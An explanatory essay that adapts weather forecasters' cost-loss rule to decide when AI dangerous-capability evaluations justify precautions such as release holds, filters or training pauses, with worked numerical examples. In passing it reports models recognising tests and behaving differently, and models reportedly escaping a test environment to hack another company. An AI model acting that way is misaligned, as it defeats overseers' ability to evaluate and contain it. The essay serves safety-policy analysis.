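# When a dangerous capability evaluation should trigger costly precautions

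## The decision and the two ways to get it wrong

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into well-defended computer systems without human guidance. AI companies run these tests on their most advanced models, usually before release, and some governments run their own. The results help determine whether and how a model is released, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the field by more than 100 independent experts.

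Evaluation results rarely settle whether a model is dangerous. In the typical hard case, a model is nearly ready, a test suggests that it may be dangerous, and someone has to decide what to do before anyone knows whether it is. For example, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that after a few days of internal tests on Astra, an upcoming model, the company concluded that it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability.

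Holding back a harmless model wastes money and time and denies people a useful tool, while releasing a dangerous one may help cause a disaster. Meteorologists have worked on the same dilemma for decades, because they too must issue warnings from imperfect evidence, and people spend money preparing for events that often don't happen. Much of their reasoning also applies to AI models.

### How evaluators test a model

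*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) distinguishes three main methods: automated assessments, expert red-teaming, and human uplift trials.

Automated benchmarks are the cheapest kind of evaluation. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can score. LAB-Bench has more than 2,400 multiple-choice questions on biology research tasks such as interpreting figures and manipulating DNA sequences. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, written by PhD-level virologists, about the practical knowledge needed for virology lab work. Evaluators can rerun a benchmark on every new version of a model and compare the scores. But a benchmark cannot reproduce the long exchange through which a person would misuse a model.

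In expert red-teaming, specialists act as attackers and try to get dangerous help from the model. A biologist might ask it to plan an experiment and then judge whether the plan would work. This takes longer, and Zhang warns that the findings depend on which experts took part and what resources they had. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) makes the more basic criticism that the exercises usually stop once harmful content appears, and that the write-ups rarely compare this content with what a determined person could have managed with an ordinary web search.

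Uplift trials make that comparison. In AI safety, uplift means an increase in human capability that results from access to AI (*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, 2026). Researchers give one group of novices a model and another group only the internet, then set both groups the same tasks. In one 2026 trial that Zhang describes, novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with internet search alone. These trials take too much time and money for developers to run one for every model.

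Developers therefore tend to combine methods. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a common sequence. Evaluators first compare the new model's benchmark scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe. If that comparison does not show that the new model is safe, they test it for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks to an attack, such as laboratory technique. If the model also does well on those tests, they may simulate a large part of the attack with human participants. A "test result" is thus often a judgement based on several tests, but the arithmetic below treats it as either an alarm or no alarm.

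### What a developer can do about an alarm

A precaution is any costly step that a developer takes because the capability may be present. Precautions differ enormously in price.

Closer monitoring usually costs least. The developer watches how people, or its own systems, use the model and steps in when something looks wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power being monitored. Stronger refusals and filters come next in cost. Developers train the model to turn down dangerous requests, and add separate programs that block dangerous questions and answers. These measures may also block honest users, such as a virology student who runs into the same filter as a would-be poisoner.

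Restricted access limits the model to selected or verified users. Anthropic restricted Mythos because of the model's hacking ability, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would limit the release of Astra for the same reason. A delayed release keeps the model from everyone for a time and costs the developer revenue. OpenAI told the US government that it planned such a delay for Astra, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Pausing training is normally the most expensive step because it delays the company's later work as well as the current model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused one stage of training on its latest models for two weeks and left its largest planned run of that kind on hold.

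This order is rough. A year's delay may cost more than a fortnight's pause, and a developer can take several of these steps at once. A developer has fewer options once it publishes a model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone can then download and run the model. Zhang stresses that nobody can reverse such a release. Users can remove the model's refusals and switch off its filters, and the developer can neither watch what they do nor withdraw the model. The developer therefore has to put any precaution it means to rely on in place before the release.

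### Score, capability and harm

Discussions of AI risk often confuse a model's test score, its capability, and the harm it could cause. The test score is what evaluators observe. The capability is what the model could do by itself or in the hands of someone who knew how to use it. The harm is what happens in the world if a person or the model uses that capability.

A score can understate a capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) states that evaluations can show a model has reached a dangerous level only if evaluators do enough elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and extra training that bring out the model's best performance. A model that refuses to answer can look like one that does not know, so some developers keep versions with reduced refusals only for testing. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested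 and may then behave differently, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists as a weakness of evaluations. A score can also overstate a capability if the test questions were in the training data, because the model may be recalling answers it could not have worked out.

The step from capability to harm is just as uncertain. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington policy institute CSIS, compares an attacker's resources to a ladder on which AI may add some rungs, such as information or computer code, while others, such as materials, equipment or enriched uranium, remain missing. A model that is of little use to a novice can therefore help a well-equipped laboratory a good deal.

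The best evidence of the gap comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory to attempt five tasks that together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading models, chosen for their strong benchmark scores and run without safety filters. The others had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without.

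The models may still have helped. With only nine successes in all, the trial could not rule out even a doubling of the success rate, and the people with models got further through nearly every stage of the work. The models also date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best. But the benchmark scores alone suggested a much bigger difference.

Because a decision needs a definite line, developers' policies set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which they require stronger precautions. Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) concedes that capability is an indirect proxy for risk, but defends using it because risk is harder to measure. Under this approach, a model counts as dangerous if it has the capability, even if nobody ever misuses it. The decision accounts for harm separately, as the expected loss from releasing such a model without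 those precautions. The trigger, which is the test result or judgement that sets a precaution in motion, can lie well below the threshold because waiting until the danger is confirmed may be too late.

### The four outcomes

If the capability is either present or absent, and the test either raises an alarm or does not, there are four possible outcomes. Weather forecasters sort their yes-or-no forecasts the same way, in a two-by-two table that pairs what they predicted with what occurred. The table and the rates below come from their work, but the AI figures are invented for illustration.

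Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 have a dangerous capability. A test flags 80 of those 100 and 180 of the 900 harmless models.

| | Capability present | Capability absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 80 hits | 180 false alarms | 260 |
| No alarm | 20 misses | 720 correct all-clears | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An alarm is a hit if the model has the dangerous capability and a false alarm if it doesn't. When the evaluation raises no alarm, the result is a miss if the model has the capability and a correct all-clear if it doesn't.

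Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, assigns a cost to each forecast outcome for storms and similar hazards. The user pays for the precaution after any alarm, true or false, suffers the loss after a miss, and pays nothing after a correct all-clear. The two ways to get the decision wrong are thus to pay for a precaution that nobody needed and to suffer a loss that a precaution might have prevented. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) describes the same two errors for AI as an unnecessary delay and the deployment of an unsafe model. In one of its worked examples, a hypothetical regulator considers the unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as the delay. The cost-loss rule uses such a ratio to determine when a precaution is worth taking.

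Four rates follow from the table.

- The base rate is the probability that the capability is present before the test result is known. Here it is 100 out of 1,000, or 10 percent.
- The hit rate is the share of dangerous models that the test flags: 80 out of 100, or 80 percent.
- The false alarm rate is the share of harmless models that the test flags: 180 out of 900, or 20 percent.
- The false alarm ratio is the share of alarms that turn out to be false: 180 out of 260, or about 69 percent.

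The last two have similar names but very different meanings. In the example, more than two in three alarms are false, but a manager who hears that the test has a false alarm rate of 20 percent may think four in five are real. Specialists also misuse the terms. According to *False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?* (2009), 10 of 26 articles that used them in the American Meteorological Society's journals between 2001 and 2007 did so inconsistently with the accepted definitions.

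The two figures are so far apart because harmless models outnumber dangerous ones by nine to one, so the fifth of harmless models that the test flags outnumber the four-fifths of dangerous models that it flags. The figures would be closer if dangerous models were more common. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, hosts a guide to checking forecasts that works through a made-up year of daily rain forecasts. The forecaster has a hit rate of 78 percent and a false alarm rate of 15 percent, fairly similar to the imagined AI test. Yet only 32 percent of the rain forecasts are false alarms, mainly because it rains on 105 of the 365 days.

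Overall accuracy doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of error. The imagined test gives the right answer for 800 of 1,000 models. A test that never raised an alarm would miss every dangerous model but still give the right answer for 900.

### What forecasters can check and AI evaluators cannot

Deciding whether to issue a tornado warning has the same structure as the decision about a nearly finished model. The forecaster sees signs of danger and must warn or stay silent before anyone knows whether a tornado will form. The imagined AI test would be respectable by official American standards for these warnings. *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025) gives the service's goals as a detection score of at least 72 percent (the average share of each tornado's duration that a warning covers)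 and a false alarm ratio of at most 71 percent. The service's warnings save lives, even though its target allows about seven in ten to be false alarms.

Forecasters, though, know their error rates because they see the outcomes. The United States had about 1,400 tornadoes a year between 2008 and 2022, and NOAA, the National Weather Service's parent agency, has said that the service issues nearly 30,000 severe storm and tornado warnings a year. *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (Brooks and Correia, 2018) compares 31 years of warnings with the tornadoes that occurred. Forecasters gave advance warning of about a quarter of tornadoes in 1986, about two-thirds by the early 2000s, and only about half from 2013 to 2016. With such a record, they can detect a change in the quality or caution of their warnings within a few years.

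AI evaluators have almost no outcomes to check their judgments against. There are few frontier models, each differs from the last, and nobody has a list of which ones were dangerous. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts this with aviation, where regulators can set an acceptable probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have data on past failures and understand how aircraft fail. Precautions make the shortage worse, because a developer who withholds a model never sees what people would have done with it. Tornado forecasters can still check their warnings, since a warning doesn't affect whether a tornado touches down.

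More testing can fill part of the gap. About three weeks after its first alarm about Astra, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it now believed the model met the critical threshold. But that conclusion rested on further evaluations, which can mislead in the same ways as the earlier ones. A forecaster can look up a hit rate of 80 percent or a false alarm rate of 20 percent in the records, but for an AI evaluation somebody has to estimate both rates and defend the estimates to people who may have reasons to prefer different ones.

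## The probability at which a precaution pays

If the people responsible for a nearly finished model have reviewed every test result and put the probability of a dangerous capability at 10 percent, they still have to decide whether that is high enough to justify a costly precaution. The answer depends on what the precaution costs and how much harm it would prevent. Meteorologists combine the two in the cost-loss rule, which they developed for people such as fruit growers and road crews, who have to pay for protection before they know what the weather will be.

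### Deriving the rule

Richardson's *Obtaining economic value from the EPS*, an article in the newsletter of the European weather centre ECMWF, uses the example of icy roads. A road authority can grit the roads at a cost C, whether or not ice forms. If it doesn't grit them and ice forms, delays and accidents cause a loss L. If no ice forms, it pays nothing. A developer with a possibly dangerous model faces a choice with the same structure, where C is the cost of the precaution and L is the expected harm from going ahead without it if the capability is present.

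| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | C | C |
| Go ahead without it | L | 0 |

The developer pays C in either case, and the table assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss.

Let p be the probability that the capability is present. The expected expense of each choice is the average of its two entries, weighted by their probabilities.

- With the precaution: p × C + (1 − p) × C = C
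- Without it: p × L + (1 − p) × 0 = pL

The precaution is cheaper on average when C is less than pL, so it is worth taking when p is greater than C/L. If C is greater than L, the precaution never pays, because p cannot exceed 1.

C and L can both include things other than money. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, allow L to include human suffering, provided that someone can put a number on it. In an article on the boy who cried wolf, Roulston and Smith fill in the same table for the villagers, whose C is mostly the work they miss while they are out on the hills. Much of the cost of delaying a model is also opportunity cost.

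The threshold C/L depends only on the stakes. The base rate and the test result affect p, but not the threshold it has to cross. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) criticises many common scores for judging weather warnings because, under them, the probability at which a forecaster does best to warn shifts from one forecast to the next.

### Where the rule came from

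The Swedish meteorologist Anders Ångström had the central idea by 1922, when he characterised users of forecasts by the ratio of the cost of protection to the value at risk, according to *Anders Ångström and his early papers on probability forecasting*. Wilks, in *Probability Forecasting, Quantitative Decision Modeling, and the Economic Value of Forecasts*, mentions a similar scheme that E. G. Bilham published in the same year, but traces the modern version to J. C. Thompson and I. I. Gringorten, who each published it in 1950. Gringorten used it to argue that the forecaster should estimate the probability and the user, who knows the costs, should make the decision. AI companies could divide the work in the same way, because an evaluator can estimate p without estimating what a delay would cost.

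Thompson and Glenn Brier published a formal derivation of the rule in 1955. Carter's *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies* (1972) restates it as an instruction to protect when the probability is above C/L, not to protect when it is below, and to do either when it equals C/L. Carter presents this as a rule for repeated decisions, since it minimises total expense in the long run. Thompson's *The Potential Economic Benefits of Improvements in Weather Forecasting* (1972) acknowledges that a business with little capital may want to protect at a lower probability, because a few early losses could ruin it. Whether a long-run average is a good guide to a single catastrophe remains in dispute.

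Allan Murphy used the rule to judge forecasts as well as decisions. In 1966 he connected it to a standard measure of forecast accuracy, and in 1977 he defined a measure of what a forecast saves a particular user. Wilks believes nobody took up the 1977 measure until Richardson rediscovered it in 2000 and Wilks himself did in 2001. Meteorologists still use the model, and Stephenson built his 2025 analysis of extreme losses on it.

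### The worked example

The following example applies the weather rule to the release of a hypothetical AI model. The figures are illustrative.

A developer has a model that may have a dangerous capability. The developer can delay the release for six weeks to strengthen the safeguards, which would cost $0.5 billion. If the capability is present and the developer releases the model without the stronger safeguards, there is a 1 percent chance of a disaster that does $1 trillion in harm. The expected loss in that case is $10 billion.

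C is therefore $0.5 billion, L is $10 billion, and C/L is 0.05, so the developer should hold the release if the probability that the capability is present is above 5 percent. At 2 percent, the expected cost of releasing the model is $0.2 billion, less than the cost of the hold. At 10 percent, it is $1 billion, twice the cost of the hold.

At the threshold, there is a 5 percent chance that the capability is present and, if it is, a 1 percent chance of disaster, so the overall chance of disaster is only 1 in 2,000. But a disaster would cost $1 trillion, so the expected loss is $0.5 billion, which equals the cost of the hold.

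The threshold is no more reliable than the estimates of C and L. If the chance of disaster from a dangerous model were 0.1 percent, the expected loss would be $1 billion and the threshold 50 percent. If that chance were 10 percent, the threshold would be 0.5 percent.

### Acting when the danger is probably absent

When the potential loss is large, a precaution can be right even though the danger is probably absent. This is the rule's most important consequence, and it is easy to forget when a precaution turns out to have been unnecessary.

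Suppose the developer faces the same decision with 100 models, each with a 10 percent probability of having the capability. Holding all of them costs $50 billion. Releasing all of them has an expected loss of $100 billion, because about ten will be dangerous. Holding is therefore the better policy by $50 billion, even though about 90 of the holds are on models that lack the capability. The other ten holds would not look like obvious successes either, because releasing all ten dangerous models would still have left about a 90 percent chance of no disaster.

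A developer who waits until the danger is more likely than not is acting as if C/L were 0.5. Thompson makes this point about forecasters who announce only the more likely outcome, and his records of 915 rain forecasts for Seattle, issued 36 hours ahead, give an idea of how much waiting can cost. If protection costs a fifth of the loss, a user who acted whenever the forecast probability reached 20 percent would have protected needlessly 216 times and been caught in the rain unprotected 61 times. A user who waited for 50 percent would have protected needlessly only 63 times but been caught unprotected 157 times. Including all spending on protection, the total expense is about 154 times the loss from one unprotected rainfall under the first policy and 200 times under the second. The first policy is therefore almost a quarter cheaper, even with more than three times as many false alarms.

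Richardson reports a starker case from forecasts of unusually warm weather. A user with a cost-loss ratio of 0.1 who acted at a forecast probability of 10 percent gained 40 percent of what perfect forecasts would have saved. The same user gained nothing by waiting until the probability passed 50 percent.

Low ratios seem common in weather decisions. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* lists published estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for protecting orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading extra aircraft fuel, and 0.125 for gritting winter roads. People making these decisions regularly have good reason to pay for protection against weather they do not expect.

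The rule also limits caution. OpenAI said it could not rule out a dangerous capability in Astra, but a company could truthfully say that whether the probability is 1 percent or 40 percent. With the stakes in the worked example, only 40 percent would justify a hold. So neither "we cannot rule it out" nor "it probably isn't dangerous" is enough to settle the decision.

### Precautions that remove only part of the loss

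Few safeguards would stop every misuse. Let e be the fraction of the loss that a precaution removes. A developer that takes the precaution pays C and, if the capability is present, still faces the remaining loss of (1 − e)L. The two expected expenses are now:

- With the precaution: C + p(1 − e)L
- Without it: pL

The precaution reduces the expected loss by peL, so it is worth taking when peL is greater than C, that is, when p is greater than C/(eL).

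If the six-week hold removes 80 percent of the expected loss, it prevents $8 billion instead of $10 billion, and the threshold rises from 5 percent to $0.5 billion/$8 billion, or 6.25 percent. If the hold removes only half the loss, the threshold is 10 percent. A less effective precaution with the same cost therefore requires stronger evidence of danger. If the hold removes only 5 percent of the loss, the threshold reaches 100 percent, and the hold has no net benefit even if the developer is certain the capability is present.

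Richardson reaches the same result from a table in which all four expenses can differ. His general version divides the cost of acting by the part of the loss that action can prevent. The rest of the loss does not affect the decision because the user bears it either way.

The preventable part of a loss can be much smaller than the total. In Thompson's survey of American farms, businesses and other activities, weather caused about $12.7 billion in losses a year, of which adequate warnings could have averted about $5.3 billion. Anyone who used the larger figure for L would have set the threshold at less than half its proper level. A developer would make the same mistake by counting harm that attackers could do just as easily with another company's model.

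### The same rule as a ratio of errors

Statisticians often set the threshold by comparing the losses from a false alarm and a miss. If these losses are F and M, the best threshold is F/(F + M). *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) applies this formula to a town's flood warnings. For a river level above three metres, the townspeople consider a miss about as bad as a false alarm, so the service should warn at a probability of 50 percent. Above four metres, they consider a miss about three times as bad, so the threshold falls to 25 percent. The hypothetical regulator who thought an unsafe deployment a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay would act at a probability of 1/101, just under 1 percent.

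This formula gives the same answer as C/L if F and M are regrets. A regret is the difference between what a choice cost and what the best choice would have cost in the same circumstances. In the worked example, the regrets in billions of dollars are:

| | Capability present | Capability absent |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the release | 0 | 0.5 |
| Release now | 9.5 | 0 |

Holding a dangerous model costs $0.5 billion but brings no regret, because it was the best available choice. Releasing that model brings a regret of $9.5 billion, which is the $10 billion loss minus the $0.5 billion the developer would have spent on the hold to avoid it. The threshold is 0.5/(0.5 + 9.5), which is again 5 percent. In symbols, F is C and M is L − C, so F/(F + M) becomes C/L.

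Switching from total expenses to regrets subtracts the same amount from both entries in a column, so it does not change which choice is better. It does change the ratio people should quote. Although the loss is 20 times the cost of the precaution, a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm.

Mixing the two kinds of figure gives the wrong threshold. If the developer puts the full $10 billion into the error formula, it gets 0.5/10.5, or about 4.8 percent. The difference is small here, but if the hold cost $5 billion, the developer would act at 33 percent when the correct threshold was 50 percent. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), a paper on machine-learning systems whose errors have unequal costs, warns against cost tables that are "economically incoherent". A table that includes the precaution's cost after a false alarm but omits it after a hit has this kind of flaw.

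People who cannot put a dollar figure on a catastrophe may still be able to say how many unnecessary delays they would accept to prevent one unsafe release. If their limit is 19, they should act when the probability that a release is unsafe reaches 5 percent, as in the worked example. *Warnings based on risk matrices* also uses this ratio to score forecasters afterwards. When the agreed threshold is 20 percent, the penalty is 0.2 for a false alarm and 0.8 for a miss, so forecasters have no incentive to warn earlier or later than the users want.

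### Choosing among several precautions

A developer usually has options besides holding the model or releasing it unchanged. Wilks gives the general rule of calculating the expected outcome of every option and choosing the best.

Thompson applies this to a construction site with several levels of protection against rain, on a scale where the worst outcome costs 1. The fullest protection costs 0.333 whatever the weather. Protection against up to an inch and a half of rain costs 0.159, but the total expense rises to 0.682 if more falls. The site manager's choice between the two depends on the probability of more than an inch and a half of rain.

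If an AI model either has the capability or lacks it, the options can be compared on a graph with p, the probability that the model has the capability, on the horizontal axis and expected expense on the vertical axis. Each option is a straight line that starts at the option's cost when p is zero and has a slope equal to the loss the option fails to prevent. The best option at any probability is the one with the lowest line.

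Suppose that the developer in the worked example can also release the model at once with extra filters, which cost $0.1 billion and remove half the expected loss. The hold again removes all of it. The three lines, in billions of dollars, are:

- Release now: 10p
- Release with filters: 0.1 + 5p
- Hold for six weeks: 0.5

| Probability that the capability is present | Release now | Release with filters | Hold for six weeks |
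|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

The lines for releasing now and releasing with filters cross at 2 percent, where both cost $0.2 billion. The lines for the filters and the hold cross at 8 percent, where both cost $0.5 billion. The developer should therefore release the model as it is below 2 percent, add the filters between 2 and 8 percent, and hold the release above 8 percent.

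Having filters as an option raises the threshold for the hold from 5 to 8 percent, because the hold costs $0.4 billion more than the filters and prevents $5 billion more in expected loss, and 0.4/5 is 8 percent. A developer that considers only the hold and the plain release will release the model without worthwhile filters at probabilities between 2 and 5 percent, and will pay for a hold at probabilities between 5 and 8 percent, where filters would be better value.

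A middle option is not always useful. If the filters cost $0.3 billion, then at every probability at least one of the other options would have a lower expected expense. At 5 percent, for instance, the filters' expected expense would be $0.55 billion, compared with $0.5 billion for either alternative.

Developers can also combine precautions, such as filters and restricted access. Each combination needs a separate calculation, because the benefits do not necessarily add up. If both measures block mostly the same attackers, the second adds its full cost but prevents little additional loss.

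## Estimating what the precaution costs and what it prevents

The worked example assumed that C was $0.5 billion and L was $10 billion. A real developer has to build both figures from smaller estimates. It can take some of them from its accounts, but others are little better than guesses.

### What a precaution costs

C covers everything people give up because of the precaution. The developer loses revenue, computing power and research time. The safeguards interrupt some of its customers' legitimate work, and security teams may have to do without a tool that would have helped them.

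No AI company appears to have published an estimate of what a voluntary release delay cost it. The nearest substitute is a forced withdrawal in June 2026, when a US export-control order made Anthropic switch off two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for almost three weeks. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) compares forecasts from before and after the order. The central forecast of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in May 2027 stayed at $93 billion, largely because the company's other models kept selling. The low end of the forecast for its stock market value fell from $750 billion to $627 billion, and recovered to about $720 billion once the government lifted the order. Much of that fall reflected fear of further government action, which a voluntary delay would not cause.

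A rough calculation can show whether $0.5 billion is a sensible order of magnitude. In August 2026, Kahn (2026) wrote in Fortune's AI newsletter that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, or about $7.5 billion every six weeks. Holding back a new model does not stop sales of the old ones. If, for illustration, the new model would have raised sales by 10 percent and two-thirds of the extra sales would have been profit, a six-week hold would cost $0.5 billion. The true cost would be lower if customers bought later, and higher if they switched permanently to a rival.

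Computing power is easier to price. OpenAI puts its monitoring overhead at roughly 20 percent but says this varies substantially between workloads. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, calls the overhead "a fifth of the machine", but OpenAI requires monitoring only for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools, and for all use of Astra with tools. Monitoring is also an ongoing cost, unlike a six-week hold.

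In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Experts estimated that OpenAI had spent $4 million to $15 million on computing to investigate, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. This is the only dollar figure for the company's response that summer, and it leaves out the engineers' time and the delayed training. OpenAI itself mentioned only "great cost and delays to frontier research".

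Those delays are probably the larger expense, but they are hard to value. OpenAI's two-week pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. The company held back its largest reinforcement learning run until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experiments on 1 September. Anthropic later delayed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called this delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

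The cost of such a delay depends on what the company does with its staff and computers in the meantime. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway. If so, the delay cost little. Investors did not seem alarmed. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares were up about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement. But Amodei announced other measures in the same essay, so the rise is weak evidence of how investors viewed the delay alone.

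Safeguards also delay customers. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 block fewer than 5 percent of sessions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. That figure includes attackers' sessions as well as those of honest users. To estimate the financial cost, a developer would need to know how many of the blocked sessions were legitimate and how much money each interruption cost the user.

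The skill that makes a model dangerous can also make it useful to security teams. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its limits on Astra would prevent some agencies and businesses from finding and fixing their own weaknesses. If a model cannot find serious security flaws, defenders lose little by waiting for it. This loss therefore arises mainly when the capability is present, whereas the basic rule assumes that C is the same either way.

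To allow for this, let D be the extra loss the precaution causes defenders if the capability is present. The expected cost of the precaution rises by pD, so the precaution is worth taking when p is greater than C/(eL − D). If the hold in the worked example removed the whole $10 billion loss but cost defenders $2 billion, the threshold would rise from 5 percent to 0.5/8, or 6.25 percent. A developer can reduce D by giving trusted defenders early access, as OpenAI planned to do with Astra, starting with a small group of testers.

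### What the loss consists of

Both parts of L, the chance that a dangerous model leads to disaster and the harm that would follow, need precise definitions, or people will estimate different things. The economist Abaluck (2026), in *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, proposes that every forecast of AI harm should specify five things:

- the decision it assumes, such as releasing a model without stronger biological safeguards
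- the outcome and its severity, such as an incident that kills at least a million people
- the date by which it must happen
- the places and people it covers
- the model's causal role, so that the incident counts only if access to the model was necessary or contributed substantially

A forecast in this form already includes p, because Abaluck's example assumes that a company releases the model but not that the model is dangerous. The forecast therefore does not give L directly. At the 5 percent threshold in the worked example, the forecast would be 1 in 2,000. A developer that multiplied it by p again would count p twice and underestimate the danger by a factor of 20.

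The severity has to be in the same units as the cost. At an illustrative $10 million per life, a million deaths amount to $10 trillion, ten times the harm in the worked example. With the same 1 percent chance of disaster, L would be $100 billion and the threshold would be 0.5 percent.

A precaution may also work against only some of the ways a disaster could happen. OpenAI distinguishes between malicious people using Astra and the model itself taking harmful actions that nobody authorised, and notes that the model could do this during development as well as after release. Delaying release therefore doesn't protect against an accident inside the company unless the developer also strengthens its internal controls.

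Suppose misuse accounts for $8 billion of the $10 billion expected loss and accidents for the other $2 billion. If the six-week hold produces filters that remove 90 percent of the loss from misuse but do nothing about accidents, it prevents $7.2 billion. The share removed, e, is 0.72, and the threshold is 0.5/7.2, or about 7 percent.

Developers publish some figures that look like estimates of e but measure something else. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick its models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, while an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. The share of requests that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41 percent to 8.5 percent. But an attacker can try again. If each of ten attempts succeeded independently at those rates, at least one would succeed over 99 percent of the time with the earlier model and about 59 percent of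 the time with Astra, a reduction of only about two-fifths.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI uses filters and account monitoring in addition to refusals, so the true reduction could be larger or smaller. The calculation still shows why a developer has to base e on an estimate of how much less harm a persistent attacker would do, and cannot use the refusal rate instead.

### When a rival releases a similar model

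A precaution prevents less harm if attackers can soon get the same help elsewhere. Suppose the risk of misuse in the worked example is spread evenly over the next 30 weeks, after which better defences make the capability much less dangerous. If a rival releases an equally capable model without strong safeguards six weeks from now, attackers can switch to it, and the precaution prevents only the first six weeks of harm, or a fifth of the total. With e at 0.2, the threshold rises from 5 percent to 0.5/(0.2 × 10), or 25 percent.

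The threshold therefore depends heavily on the developer's lead. If the rival needs 24 weeks, e is 0.8 and the threshold is 6.25 percent. In the passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei adds that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. On his figures, an e of 0.2 is plausible in a close race but too low for a developer with a lead of several months. It is also too low for accidents, because a rival's release does not make the developer's own model less likely to cause one.

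Competition can also raise C if customers leave during the delay. If the hold cost $1 billion instead of $0.5 billion and e were 0.2, the threshold would be 50 percent. Some people think a delay by one company could even do harm. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, imagined that AI had about an 80 percent chance of turning out well if the most careful company moved quickly, but only 60 percent if a rival did. On those assumptions, e would be negative for a careful company that stopped alone, and no probability of danger would justify the delay.

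All these calculations hold the rival's behaviour fixed, but a visible precaution may change it. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that responsible practices spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and reports that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. He believes customers and the media sometimes exert similar pressure.

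The formula can also account for this argument. If r is the probability that the rival responds with equally effective precautions, e becomes 0.2 + 0.8r. When r is 25 percent, e is 0.4 and the threshold falls from 25 to 12.5 percent. When r is 50 percent, the threshold is about 8 percent. Even a modest chance of influencing the rival can therefore justify a precaution that would otherwise seem futile.

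A delay's influence on rivals is uncertain. Amodei's evidence comes mainly from recruitment, and a rival may be more willing to copy a popular workplace practice than to give up weeks of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company racing to stay ahead also encourages others to race. The events of 2026 fit either view. Shortly before OpenAI announced its pause in August, Anthropic maintained that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic delayed its own training three months later, but described this as a proactive step to meet a higher safety standard, not as a response to OpenAI.

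An agreement among companies would be more reliable than one company setting an example. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in the prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they both held back. If every company with a comparable model took the same precaution, attackers couldn't avoid it by switching to another of those models, and customers would have less reason to leave. The agreement would therefore raise e and lower C.

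### Whose costs and losses count

In the worked example, the developer suffered the whole loss, but most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people. Suppose the developer would bear only 5 percent of the harm, through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its reputation.

| | Cost of the hold | Expected loss if the capability is present | Cost-loss ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | 100% |
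| Society | $0.5 billion | $10 billion | 5% |

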